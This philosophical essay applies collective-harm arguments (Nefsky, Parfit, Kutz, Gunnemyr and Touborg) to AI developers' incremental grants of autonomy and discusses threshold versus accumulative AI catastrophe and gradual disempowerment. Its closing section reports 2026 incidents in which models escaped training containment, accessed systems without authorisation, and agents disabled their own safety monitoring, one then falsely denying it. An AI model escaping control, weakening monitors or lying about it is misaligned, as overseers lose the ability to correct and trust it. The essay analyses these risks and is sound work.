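Nefsky's own objection doesn't depend on how large an act's expected harm is. She imagines two people. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor pool, often flies away for the weekend, and on most Sundays drives her SUV along a scenic highway for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning and hardly ever drives, but once in a while she takes her grandmother's old Toyota to the woods for a hike.

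Suppose that both go out one Sunday. Green's car uses less fuel per mile, but she drives further, so the two trips produce the same emissions. The women enjoy their trips equally, so the expected harm and benefit are the same for both. Anyone who judges the trips by these alone must condemn both or neither. If neither is wrong, then none of Lavish's other Sunday trips is wrong either. If both are wrong, then it is wrong for Green to drive to the woods. Nefsky finds both conclusions implausible, even if Green could have taken a two-hour bus instead.

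Someone who judges acts by their expected harm could say that Lavish is still much worse, because she acts wrongly far more often. Nefsky answers that Green doesn't seem to act wrongly at all. Saying that a rare outing means more to Green doesn't help either, because Lavish may enjoy her drive more as a ritual, and Green doesn't seem to need an especially good time to justify her hike. Some moral theories let people give extra weight to their own projects, but that would make both trips easier to justify.

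One could also judge the women's lives as a whole, since Lavish takes the small risk again and again. But Nefsky points out that on the standard view of expected utility, one can't condemn the whole pattern without condemning at least some of its drives. A simpler difficulty is that if Lavish enjoys every drive equally, fifty drives carry fifty times the risk but also give fifty times the pleasure, so if one drive is worth the risk, all fifty are.

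Judging the two women differently requires some limit on how much a person may emit, whatever pleasure she gets from it. Nefsky recommends what she calls an imperfect obligation, which requires people to avoid harmful kinds of act often enough, but not every time. Green can meet this obligation and still take her drive, but Lavish can't meet it while living as she does.

Broome's figures suggest that judging by expected harm would allow an enjoyable drive in the climate case. He estimates, very roughly, that a tonne of carbon dioxide shortens other people's lives by four hours in total, and he cites an estimate of $185 for the harm it does. A drive that emits 25 kilograms would then shorten other people's lives by about six minutes in total, or do less than $5 of damage. If the outing is worth more than that to each woman, both may go. Broome thinks $185 is probably too low, but the harm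 would have to be many times greater to rule out a day that someone really enjoys.

### A careless and a careful developer

Suppose a careless developer has removed dozens of approval requests this year because users found them annoying, while a careful developer has removed two, each after months of testing. Both are about to remove the same approval request from a coding agent, saving their users the same few seconds. According to Nefsky's argument, both developers should get the same verdict.

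But two developers who remove the same prompt are usually taking different steps, because what the prompt prevents depends on the agent's other permissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, has the same effect whether it comes from Lavish's car or Green's, because the gas spreads evenly through the atmosphere. The prompt may be the last check on the careless developer's agent, which can already spend money and run all night, but one of several on the careful developer's agent. Removing it then causes more expected harm in the careless developer's case, so one can object to that step without objecting to the careful developer's.

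Suppose, then, that the two agents have identical permissions and the careless developer removed its other prompts from unrelated products. The expected harm may still differ, because it depends on evidence. If the careful developer has tested its agent and is 99% sure it is far from any danger, its step might carry 800 expected deaths. The careless developer has no idea where it is in the series, so it has to use the average of 80,000. The dilemma returns only if both developers have the same evidence, in which case the careless developer has been careful about at least this step.

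If everything relevant is the same, the two should get the same verdict, but that is much easier to accept when the stakes are catastrophic. Suppose removing the prompt adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability that everyone dies. It doesn't seem too demanding to forbid the careful developer to do this to save a few seconds. The developer's past care doesn't justify the added risk, just as twenty years of faithful inspections wouldn't justify an engineer in skipping one of a reactor's valves.

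Nefsky leaves some room for this answer. She says that if every drive had a fairly high chance of doing substantial harm, morality could reasonably forbid Green to go hiking by car. A 1 in 100,000 chance is not high, however, so it matters why Green is excused. Her drive is very unlikely to make a difference, and its expected harm is also small. If the low probability were enough to excuse her, it would also excuse a developer who took a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone to save its users a few seconds. It is more plausible that she is excused because the expected harm is small, which is not true of the developer's risk.

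An imperfect obligation would also be a poor rule for steps this dangerous if it let a developer take one occasionally. Nefsky doesn't claim that every obligation of this kind is imperfect. She is open to a stricter rule against buying factory-farmed meat, and notes that even an imperfect obligation might allow people to buy it only very rarely.

Her dilemma is a stronger objection when the steps really are far from danger. Suppose that removing a prompt has a 1 in 10 trillion chance of causing the catastrophe, which is less than a thousandth of an expected death, and saves millions of people a few seconds each. Both developers are then allowed to remove it. The careless developer is also allowed to remove a thousand such prompts, just as Lavish is allowed to take a thousand drives, yet the developer still seems to be doing something wrong.

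If all thousand steps are that safe, the developer's conduct probably seems wrong because it never checked. Steps of autonomy differ greatly, unlike Lavish's drives, which are so alike that looking into each one would tell her little. A developer that removes prompts without investigating them will sooner or later remove one that mattered. Its decision not to investigate has its own expected harm, which may be large even if most of the steps that follow are harmless.

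## Reasons against a step that makes no difference

Suppose a developer can show that its next step will neither change the outcome nor make catastrophe more likely. Expected harm then gives the developer no reason to hold back. But each of Parfit's two shooters seemed to act wrongly, even though neither made the man's death more likely, so the step may be wrong in the same way. Philosophers who think so have looked for the reason in the group a person acts with, in fairness to others, and in ways of contributing to an outcome without changing it.

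### Parfit on sets of acts

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit proposed that an act that harms nobody may be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Similarly, an act that benefits nobody may be what someone ought to do because it is one of a set that together benefit people. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference by itself, but the man would have lived without the two of them, so both were wrong. The same goes for torturers who each press a button, even if no single press makes anyone's pain worse.

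If the 1,000 steps together cause a catastrophe, every one of them seems to be wrong under this principle. A developer could not excuse removing a prompt by showing that the other 999 steps would have been enough to cause it.

It is hard to say which acts belong to the set that together hurt the victim. Nefsky points out that a torturer can reply that his turn of the dial made no difference, so it isn't in the set. We could count everyone who turned the dial, but the torturer can still ask why turning it makes him one of the people who did the harm.

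This problem is harder for developers because their steps are not all alike. Suppose the catastrophe happens through an agent that had network access and ran all night. Another step of autonomy let a text editor on a disconnected computer save files without asking. It is hard to believe that this step was wrong because of what the agent did. But to leave it out of the set, we have to ask what it contributed, and the principle was meant to avoid that question.

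Parfit added further principles to define the group. According to Nefsky, he admitted in 1986 that they did not cover acts that cannot make a difference by themselves, which were the acts he wanted to condemn.

### Why Parfit withdrew the principle

The principle came from Parfit's chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", which lists ignoring the effects of what people do together as one of the five. In *What We Together Do*, he writes that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to these effects.

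One of Parfit's reasons is that the group is hard to define. He thinks its members can only be the people whose acts have a real effect, even if nobody can perceive it. But then the effect of each act already explains why the act is wrong, and the group adds nothing to the explanation. Another problem is how strong each member's reason is. Like Kagan, Parfit rejects equal shares of the total, except where every act has the same effect. For example, a pint that only makes a full water cart overflow relieves nobody.

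Parfit now explains cases like the two shooters by what each man had reason to believe, though he had also thought that they could not be explained without the group. If neither man knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was about to kill someone, so each acted wrongly in the subjective sense and deserves blame. If they agreed in advance to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would, and the agreement was wrong because of its effects. The case is difficult if they made no agreement and each was certain the other would shoot. Parfit then asks about their motives, which may deserve blame, but he no longer says that either man's shot was objectively wrong. They acted wrongly together, but he thinks it was an error to infer that each of them acted wrongly.

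On this later view, a step that in fact changes nothing is not objectively wrong, though a developer may still be wrong to take it given what it has reason to believe. Suppose a catastrophe will follow unless two developers both withhold network access. If withholding access has no downside, Parfit thinks each should do so as long as there is any chance that the other will too. If their users would lose something, each developer has to weigh that loss against the chance that the other will withhold access, as in any calculation of expected harm.

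Anyone who is sure that both shooters act wrongly, whatever their motives or knowledge, will find this too lenient. Parfit still thinks it can be useful in practice to think about groups. A driver in Los Angeles who hasn't repaired his exhaust may feel no sympathy for people he harms imperceptibly, and remembering that he belongs to a group that does them great harm may help him.

### Whether developers share a project

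In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz defines the group by its members' intentions. As Nefsky explains his account, people act together when each intends to do their part in a shared project and they have roughly the same project in mind. If two people are building a sandcastle and one fills a bucket to wet the sand, that is part of what they do together, but it isn't if she fills it to pour over her friend's head.

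Kutz thinks that everyone who takes part in a project is in a sense an author of all of it and can be accountable for its consequences, even unintended ones. In his example, two friends go on a picnic, and one ruins a bed of flowers with the blanket while the other is fetching drinks from the car. The friend who fetched the drinks did nothing to the flowers, but he may still owe the gardener an apology.

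The picnicker did nothing wrong, however, as Kutz agrees. A defender of this approach can argue that a torturer does act wrongly because he knows what the project will do to the victim, whereas the picnicker had no reason to expect any damage. Nefsky thinks people will disagree about whether this is enough. Someone who knows that taking part will not make the victim's pain any worse might still ask why taking part is wrong.

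Engineers in the same company probably share a project in Kutz's sense. One removes a prompt, another connects the agent to the network, and a third lets it run for longer. All of them intend to help build a more autonomous agent. None of them intends a catastrophe, but Kutz holds people accountable for unintended consequences too, so none of them could escape accountability for what the agent did by pointing out how small their change was.

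Competing companies usually don't share a project. Each wants its own agent to succeed, and a rival's new feature may be a setback for it. The companies may all be moving toward more autonomy, but only in the way that drivers all warm the planet without a joint project. Kutz calls harm of that kind unstructured. Companies that wrote a common technical standard so their agents could trade with one another would be an exception, because they would share at least that project.

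Kahn writes about harms caused by people who have no shared way of making decisions and don't intend to act as a group. Kahn thinks these people have a duty to organise, because otherwise they will keep contributing to the problem. For AI developers, that would mean seeking an agreement about which steps to take. This duty is demanding, but it doesn't make any particular step wrong in the meantime.

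Nefsky's main objection is that Kutz's account already assumes the act is useful to the project. She imagines that each torturer gets fifty dollars for turning the dial. One of them works out that his turn will make no difference to the pain and only then decides to take the money. He probably just intends to earn fifty dollars without harming anyone. We can say he is doing his part in torturing the victim only if we think turning the dial contributes to it, which he denies.

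Kutz also allows that people can do their part by expressing support for a project, as voters may express that they belong to a political community. Nefsky replies that an altruist with a pint of water could then do his part just as well by wearing a T-shirt in support of the rescue, so expressing support would not explain why he should put his water in the cart.

This objection is strong against the torturer but weaker against the engineers. Removing a prompt makes the agent more autonomous, so the engineer who removes it contributes to what the team is trying to build. The catastrophe would be a consequence of the project, like the damage to the flowers. Being accountable for it would still not mean that the engineers had acted wrongly. That depends on how far they could expect the project to end in catastrophe, which is again a question about risk.

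Wieland and van Oeveren have proposed that people participate in a harm if they add to some underlying quantity, such as the greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, that causes the harm because enough others add to it too. This account requires no shared intention, so it would also cover competitors. Nefsky (2023) examines it in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*.

Her counterexample is a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Two starving hikers have no money. One passer-by puts in $5 and another puts in $10, which together buy three bars. A third has only a quarter, which would bring the total to $15.25, still enough for only three bars. The quarter would add to the money that feeds the hikers, so on this account there is a moral reason to put it in, but it would plainly be useless. Letting the disconnected text editor save its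 files adds to the total autonomy of AI systems in much the same way.

### Fairness to those who hold back

Garrett Cullity, in *Pooled Beneficence* (2000), argues that it can be unfair not to act even when acting would make no difference. If a group has an obligation to prevent some harm, and most of its members are doing what that requires, then anyone who leaves the work to them is not doing his share. Suppose most of the torturers turn down the fifty dollars for turning the dial, in order to spare the victim. Even if one more turn would hurt nobody, a torturer who takes the money makes an exception of himself.

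On this view, a developer acts unfairly if it grants network access to win customers from competitors that are withholding it to keep the danger down. But Cullity doesn't claim that a group's obligation always passes to its members. Until someone starts to meet the obligation, nobody is taking advantage of anyone else. So if no developer is withholding access, fairness gives none of them a reason to go first, and the no-difference argument is most tempting in that situation.

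Glover, whose paper was the source of Parfit's drops of water, thought this kind of fairness was not worth caring about. If eight people need to push a car up a hill and two of them sit and watch, the other six have to push harder. But when someone stays at home instead of voting, the other voters don't have to do any more. Nefsky thinks Glover has missed Cullity's point that the person who stays at home relies on others to do what they all ought to do. Her own objection uses a different version of the car example.

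She imagines a man called Small, who has the muscles of a two-year-old, pushing a car with other people. His pushing doesn't make the car go faster or anyone else's work easier, however hard he tries. Small may owe the others something, and if there is a useful job he can do, fairness may require him to do it. But pushing can't be his fair share of the work, because it doesn't help move the car.

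If thousands of people were all as weak as Small and could move the car only by pushing together, it would seem that each of them should push. Nefsky agrees, but she takes this as a sign that one person's push is useful in such a case. Fairness can then determine how to divide the work, but a separate explanation is needed for why one person's push contributes to it.

Matching what the others have given up is not enough either. An altruist who pours his pint of water onto the sand is as thirsty as those who donated theirs, and a developer could match its rivals' sacrifice by burning the same amount of money, but neither would help the people in danger.

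Nefsky finds the same gap in broader moral theories. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, and he argued that nobody could will that everyone refuse to help people in need. This argument doesn't rule out keeping the pint if adding it to the cart wouldn't help.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky therefore rejects the assumption that an act is useless if it makes no difference. Some philosophers think that any part in causing a harm is enough. Katz, for example, doubts that buying something counts as joining a group action, but argues that a purchase still contributes causally to a harm that would have happened without it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, is stricter. She thinks that some causal contributions are superfluous, and that a contribution helps only if it makes progress towards the outcome.

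In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she gives a test for telling them apart, which the philosopher James Fanciullo sets out in *What Is the Point of Helping?* Suppose an act could be part of what causes an outcome. It could help to bring the outcome about if and only if, at the time of acting, the outcome might still fail to happen at least partly because too few people act that way.

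Nefsky's example of a superfluous contribution is a driver who pays for parking after six o'clock, when it is free. A police officer sees time left on the meter and doesn't write a ticket. The coins are part of the reason the driver got no ticket, but the driver was never in danger of getting one for lack of coins. In *The problem of collective impact*, Asker (2023) gives the example of passengers on a leaking ship who scoop out enough water to keep it afloat. Infallible pumps would otherwise have started just before it was too late, so every bucketful was superfluous even though it was part of what saved the ship.

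A step of autonomy could help to bring about a catastrophe if three things are true:

- The step could be part of what causes the catastrophe.
- The catastrophe might happen.
- The catastrophe might not happen, at least partly because developers take too few such steps.

A developer then has a reason not to take the step, even if the harm would grow without a threshold and no single step could make a difference. The text editor fails the first condition if nothing it does could lead to a catastrophe. Nefsky's test is better than Parfit's principle in this respect, because it explains why some steps don't belong with the dangerous ones.

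The reason disappears once the outcome is settled. Nefsky imagines a perfectly reliable machine that will fill the water cart whatever the altruists do, and thinks this would remove at least much of their reason to donate. She feels that the last torturer should not turn the dial even when the victim's agony is already inevitable, but she regards this as a separate problem about why people should not be involved in harm they can't prevent.

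Fanciullo doubts that the test separates useful acts from useless ones. He replaces the other 9,999 altruists with a single mechanism that will release either 9,999 pints of water or none. The men's thirst might go unrelieved for lack of it, so it seems that one more pint could help. Yet the extra pint looks pointless, because nobody would notice it among 9,999 others and it would relieve nobody by itself.

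Nefsky could answer that her condition is about too few acts, and a mechanism doesn't act. Fanciullo then supposes 9,999 separate mechanisms, each as likely as an altruist to release a pint. Nefsky's answer would imply that nobody with a pint has any reason to add it, even if everyone else on Earth will die of thirst without enough water. It would be just as odd if a developer's reason to withhold a permission depended on whether people or automatic updates would grant the other 999.

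The objection that matters most for developers is that the reason may be too weak. Asker argues that Nefsky's view fails by its author's own standards. Nefsky wants a reason that a little extra pleasure or convenience would not easily outweigh, and she criticises expected-harm arguments because they sometimes don't provide one. According to Asker, helping also fails to provide one in some of the relevant cases.

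Removing a prompt may save millions of people a few seconds each. Nefsky's test requires only that a catastrophe be possible and that the step could play a part in it, so a step can pass whether the danger is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 trillion. To weigh the step against the time it saves, the developer needs to know how likely the catastrophe is and how much the step contributes to it. If the step leaves the probability unchanged, it is hard to see how to measure its contribution.

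### Making a catastrophe more secure

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022) come closer to a measure in *Reasons for action*. They say people have a reason to act if doing so makes a good outcome more secure and a bad one less secure. Roughly, an outcome that happens is more secure the more things would have had to be different to prevent it, and one that doesn't happen is less secure the further it was from happening.

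In one of their examples, two engineers at a nuclear plant notice a fault and both press a button that shuts the reactor down. Either press would have been enough. But because both pressed it, two people would have had to act differently for a disaster to happen, instead of one. Each engineer therefore made the shutdown more secure, although neither changed the outcome.

In another example, three people have boats on a lake whose ecosystem will collapse if two or more of them use a cheap toxic paint. All three use it. If one of them had chosen the safe paint, the ecosystem would still have collapsed, but only one other person would have had to switch to save it, rather than two. So each of them had a reason to choose the safe paint.

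The same counting works for the drops of water. Suppose 6,000 others have given their pints and the men's thirst is fully relieved at 9,000. If one more altruist gives his pint, another 2,999 people would have to change their minds to reach that point, instead of the 3,000 needed if he keeps it. The figure of 9,000 is arbitrary, but any other reasonable figure gives the same result, so it doesn't matter that "fully relieved" is vague.

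Suppose that the steps of autonomy are interchangeable, that a catastrophe follows if developers take at least 640 of them, and that other developers will take 700. If one more developer takes a step, avoiding the catastrophe would require leaving out 62 of the others' steps. If it holds back, leaving out 61 would be enough. Its step doesn't change whether the catastrophe happens, but it makes the catastrophe more secure, so the developer has a reason not to take it. If the others will take only 500 steps, the developer's step reduces the number of further steps needed for a catastrophe from 140 to 139.

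Gunnemyr and Touborg use a game show to argue that their view improves on Nefsky's. Two contestants who can't see each other each win a million dollars if both raise a hand or both keep their hands down. Both raise a hand and win. Keeping a hand down could have helped if the other contestant had done the same, so on Nefsky's test each also had a reason to keep a hand down. But since the other contestant raised a hand, keeping one down would have lost them both the money. Gunnemyr and Touborg's view avoids this mistake because they assess security based on what the other contestant actually does.

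The answer depends, however, on which possibilities we count. If we treat the other boat owners' choices as fixed, the lake was lost whatever the third one did, and the third could not have made that outcome more or less secure. Gunnemyr and Touborg acknowledge this and think it explains why people hesitate over such cases. They count every choice open to everyone involved because they accept moral harmony, the principle that if all the people in a situation do what they have objective reason to do, they will reach the best outcome open to them. Since the lake died, someone must have failed to act on a reason, and because the three owners are in the same position, all of them must have.

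Parfit rejects that demand in his 1988 draft. He sees no reason why a theory of what each person should do must guarantee the best result for the group. Each person may do the best he can, given what the others do, while the group does worse than it could have. Someone who makes the no-difference argument can say the same about the lake. The security view will therefore appeal mainly to people who already think the argument must be wrong.

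Security also differs from probability, because it depends on how many choices would have to be different, not on how likely anyone is to make them differently. If the others are determined to take their 700 steps, holding back makes the catastrophe less secure but no less likely. Gunnemyr and Touborg leave open how strong these reasons are, so their view, like Nefsky's, gives a developer no way to weigh such a reason against the benefits of the step.

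Tiefensee (2022) questions treating cases with and without a threshold in the same way. She argues that cases without a threshold pose very different moral problems from cases with one, unless some specific and probably unlikely assumptions about causation and indeterminacy are true.

*Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, applies the idea of security to these harder cases, including ones where there may be no fact about whether the total is harmful. It argues that people still have a reason not to make harm more secure, even when their act neither settles the outcome nor straightforwardly affects its probability. This reason is pro tanto, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it.

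On this view, a developer has some reason not to take a step that makes a loss of control more secure, even if there is no exact point at which people lose control and no fact about what the step contributed. But it is unclear why the people at risk should care about security if it has no bearing on what is likely to happen to them. The reason would matter most to a developer that has already shown its step adds no risk, and a few seconds of its users' time might outweigh it.

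## Whether an AI catastrophe would come at a threshold or by accumulation

If an AI system escaped human control in a single afternoon, one permission might have made the difference, so the catastrophe would be a triggering case. If instead people's influence declined over several decades, a little with each job and decision they handed to machines, there might be no threshold, and Nefsky's objection that harm can grow without one would apply. The averaging argument works in either case, but looking for the dangerous step makes sense only if there is one.

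### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes between catastrophes that come at a threshold and those that come by accumulation. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent decline in humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh calls the risk decisive if the catastrophe would be abrupt and large-scale. Her main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over computers, which make it better at acquiring everything else, and it eliminates people because they might switch it off.

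The risk is accumulative if many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this threatens human survival by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer believe official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

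The main objection to the decisive picture is that it relies on AI becoming vastly more capable in a short time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists several critics of this assumption, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who think its premises about accelerating growth lack support. Others expect shortages of computing power or physical limits to slow AI progress. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the claim that this progress is confined to particular fields. That claim has become less plausible, since Anthropic's models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023 and now use computers and carry out long tasks by themselves (Anthropic, 2026). A better argument in the catalogue is that a system improving itself would meet increasing friction. But even if capabilities grow slowly,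 a system could still reach a point at which it suddenly escapes.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but most of those economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

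### Steps that make society more fragile

Kagan's reasoning applies quite directly to the view that catastrophe would come at a threshold, because a developer who can't tell which permission would let the system escape has some chance of granting it.

The accumulative picture seems to suit Nefsky better, because each disruption weakens society only a little. But Kasirzadeh's definition still ends with a triggering event. Similarly, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control with no single defining cause, which ends when a critical event sets off the catastrophe. The collapse is therefore sudden, but the event that sets it off may be a cyberattack rather than a step of autonomy. The step reduces the size of the shock that society can survive.

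Suppose one shock will strike, and its size is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100,000. At first society can withstand a shock of any of these sizes, but each step of autonomy lowers the largest shock it can withstand by one. After 1,000 steps, it can withstand shocks only up to size 99,000. The probability of collapse is then 1%, and each step has added 1 in 100,000 to that probability, as in the averaging example.

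The result is different, however, for a developer who is certain that the other 999 steps will go ahead. If there were one fixed threshold at 640 interchangeable steps, that developer could be sure its own step made no difference. Here it can't be sure, because the other 999 steps leave society able to withstand a shock of up to 99,001, and one more step decides the outcome if the shock is exactly that size. The chance of this is still 1 in 100,000, however many steps other developers take.

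In reality, small shocks are more common than large ones, so each step would probably add more risk than the one before, as society became vulnerable to smaller shocks. The example also assumes that every step weakens society, though some steps are harmless.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that requires neither a takeover nor a final shock. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or striking, and, less obviously, because none of them can run without human work. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens has a reason to educate them, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI systems did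 most of the work, any state could end up in that position.

Competition pushes society toward replacing people with AI. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. As people earn less, they can spend less, so companies have less reason to make what people want. The companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence governments and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

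Some remedies could make the problem worse. For example, if the state supports everyone from taxes on AI profits, people become more dependent on a state that has less need of them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have less and less say in what happens, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Either could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. A developer might test an agent that is allowed to spend money, find that it buys exactly what its owner asked for, and still miss this kind of harm. Kulveit and colleagues would instead measure things like the total amount AI systems spend without supervision and the share of major corporate decisions they make.

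Probably the most serious objection to both gradual accounts comes from Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička argues that they include only feedback that makes things worse, and that the people in them hardly resist. People whose livelihoods or freedoms were in danger have often organised. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters more recently went on strike for rules about AI. Laws and institutions also differ greatly between countries. Jedlička therefore expects history to branch, with reversals and sudden breaks, instead of sliding in one direction.

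Jedlička somewhat overstates what the two accounts leave out. Kasirzadeh's illustration of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, although they expect states to use AI to predict and suppress it. The machine-breakers only partly support his case, because he says himself that their direct impact was often short-lived. But for humanity to lose its influence permanently and everywhere, resistance would have to fail in every country, and neither account gives enough reason to expect that.

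### What gradual disempowerment implies for a single step

Accumulation fits Nefsky's view best. There may be no single permission that takes people from having influence over their society to having none, in which case Kagan is wrong to look for one that triggers the loss. A developer could still have a reason not to grant a permission, either because doing so would help bring about the loss or because such steps add to the harm on average.

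Kulveit and colleagues do not rule out thresholds, however. One open research question they list is how to find the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Parts of the process could be abrupt even if the whole is gradual. For example, a few votes in a parliament may decide whether it passes a law that lets AI systems own property.

Jedlička's work suggests that a single decision may also matter because it is hard to undo. In 1846, an Act of Parliament settled a dispute between British railway companies over how far apart to lay their rails, and it shaped the industry from then on. A default setting in a popular agent might have a similar effect if other companies build their products around it. An early step could then matter more than the average one, even though the agent can do very little. A step might also lower the risk by provoking enough opposition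 to prevent further steps.

### Whether developers can find a threshold

Even if there is a threshold, a developer has to know roughly where it is to stay clear of it. AI companies have tried to set capability thresholds, or levels of ability that require stronger safeguards, in advance. Two of the thresholds in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 are particularly relevant to autonomy.

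The first concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, where "misaligned" means roughly that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It covers systems that meet three conditions:

- People rely on them heavily.
- They have extensive access to sensitive assets.
- They have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed action and for subterfuge.

A system crosses the threshold if these conditions make it plausible that it could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems that AI companies use internally, which could interfere with the training of their successors or with evidence about their safety.

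People decide how much to rely on a system and how much access to give it, so steps of autonomy can take it across this threshold without the model becoming more capable. But "heavily", "extensive", "moderate" and "plausible" are vague, so it would be hard to identify which permission took the system across.

The second threshold, for automated research, looks more precise. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if AI makes two years' normal progress in one, for reasons that probably include the automation of research. For example, if computing power and the efficiency with which developers use it each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and the accelerated year would need an 81-fold gain.

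It is hard to know how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research just as progress would otherwise have halved, perhaps because of a chip shortage. The overall pace then stays the same. In July, Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the pace might not change. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

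Anthropic had already described similar problems in February 2026, when it announced a rewrite of the policy. Its models had clearly come close to some of the earlier thresholds, but it often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In the unclear cases, Anthropic adopted the stronger safeguards anyway, as someone reasoning from expected harm would.

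OpenAI has faced the same uncertainty. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported only "preliminary evidence" that an upcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document a structured safety argument before continuing certain advanced training runs. It acknowledged that these arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. Experience with one model may therefore be a poor guide to where the danger begins for the next.

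This is a problem for the developer at step 100 who claims the danger starts only after step 600. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer between its current models and a threshold. It replaced that rule with more general requirements in 2024, partly because evaluation methods could not yet predict how large the buffer should be. Given these companies' experience, it is hard to believe a figure as precise as step 600 for a powerful agent.

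### Lines drawn by policy

A company's threshold is a decision about when to act, and the danger may not rise sharply at that point. Driving at 31 miles per hour where the limit is 30 is hardly more dangerous than driving at 30. Similarly, AI that makes research twice as fast need not be much more dangerous than AI that makes it 1.9 times as fast.

A model just short of a capability threshold could be more dangerous than a more capable model just past it, if the less capable one gets weaker safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold.

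Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic used to treat a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as a threshold that automatically required stronger safeguards. In 2024 it made that ability a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had decided that the levels it first had in mind didn't require those safeguards. This decision didn't make the models any safer. OpenAI has a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which depends on legal limits on computing power. Its older framework does not, and may define catastrophic risk differently, so the same model could cross a threshold in only one of the two frameworks.

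Some policy thresholds, however, are meant to mark a real change. Anthropic intends its research threshold to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up research that leads to still better AI. If that process took off, the danger could rise quickly. But it might start gradually, and a company could set its threshold well before or well after the start.

### Incidents in 2026

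Several incidents in 2026 had effects that people could trace to a particular gap or instruction. In one, an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during an internal test of its hacking abilities. OpenAI tightened permissions and network access and paused its largest planned training run of one kind (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). It also moved resources towards safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026).

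In September, an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the restrictions around its training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November. It now trains such models without live internet access, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

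The other cases involved agents that went beyond their instructions. Some accessed government websites without authorisation, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. In October, ABC News described two more cases in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

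These cases refute the claim that no single permission or instruction ever makes a difference. If OpenAI had closed the gap, the research model could not have reached the internet through it. The monitoring cases also suggest that a developer can't identify every increase in autonomy by listing its own decisions. Nobody decided to let the agents weaken the monitoring, but the agents treated an ordinary instruction as permission to do so.

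None of the incidents shows where a threshold for catastrophe lies, though. The research model's internet access did not lead to mass death or a permanent loss of control, and OpenAI could still pause the model's training. To call the gap a near miss, one would need to know what the model would have done with wider access, and whether anything else would have stopped it. It is also unclear how much closing the gap would have achieved, because a persistent model that is stopped by one barrier may look for a way round it. Beaumont reports that another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI delayed it because it did not meet the company's safety standards.

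Weakening the monitoring does no harm by itself, but it makes later harm harder to notice. Anthropic's misalignment threshold is about sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of catastrophe, and the company says irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. OpenAI noticed what its agents had done, so it had a chance to repair the damage.

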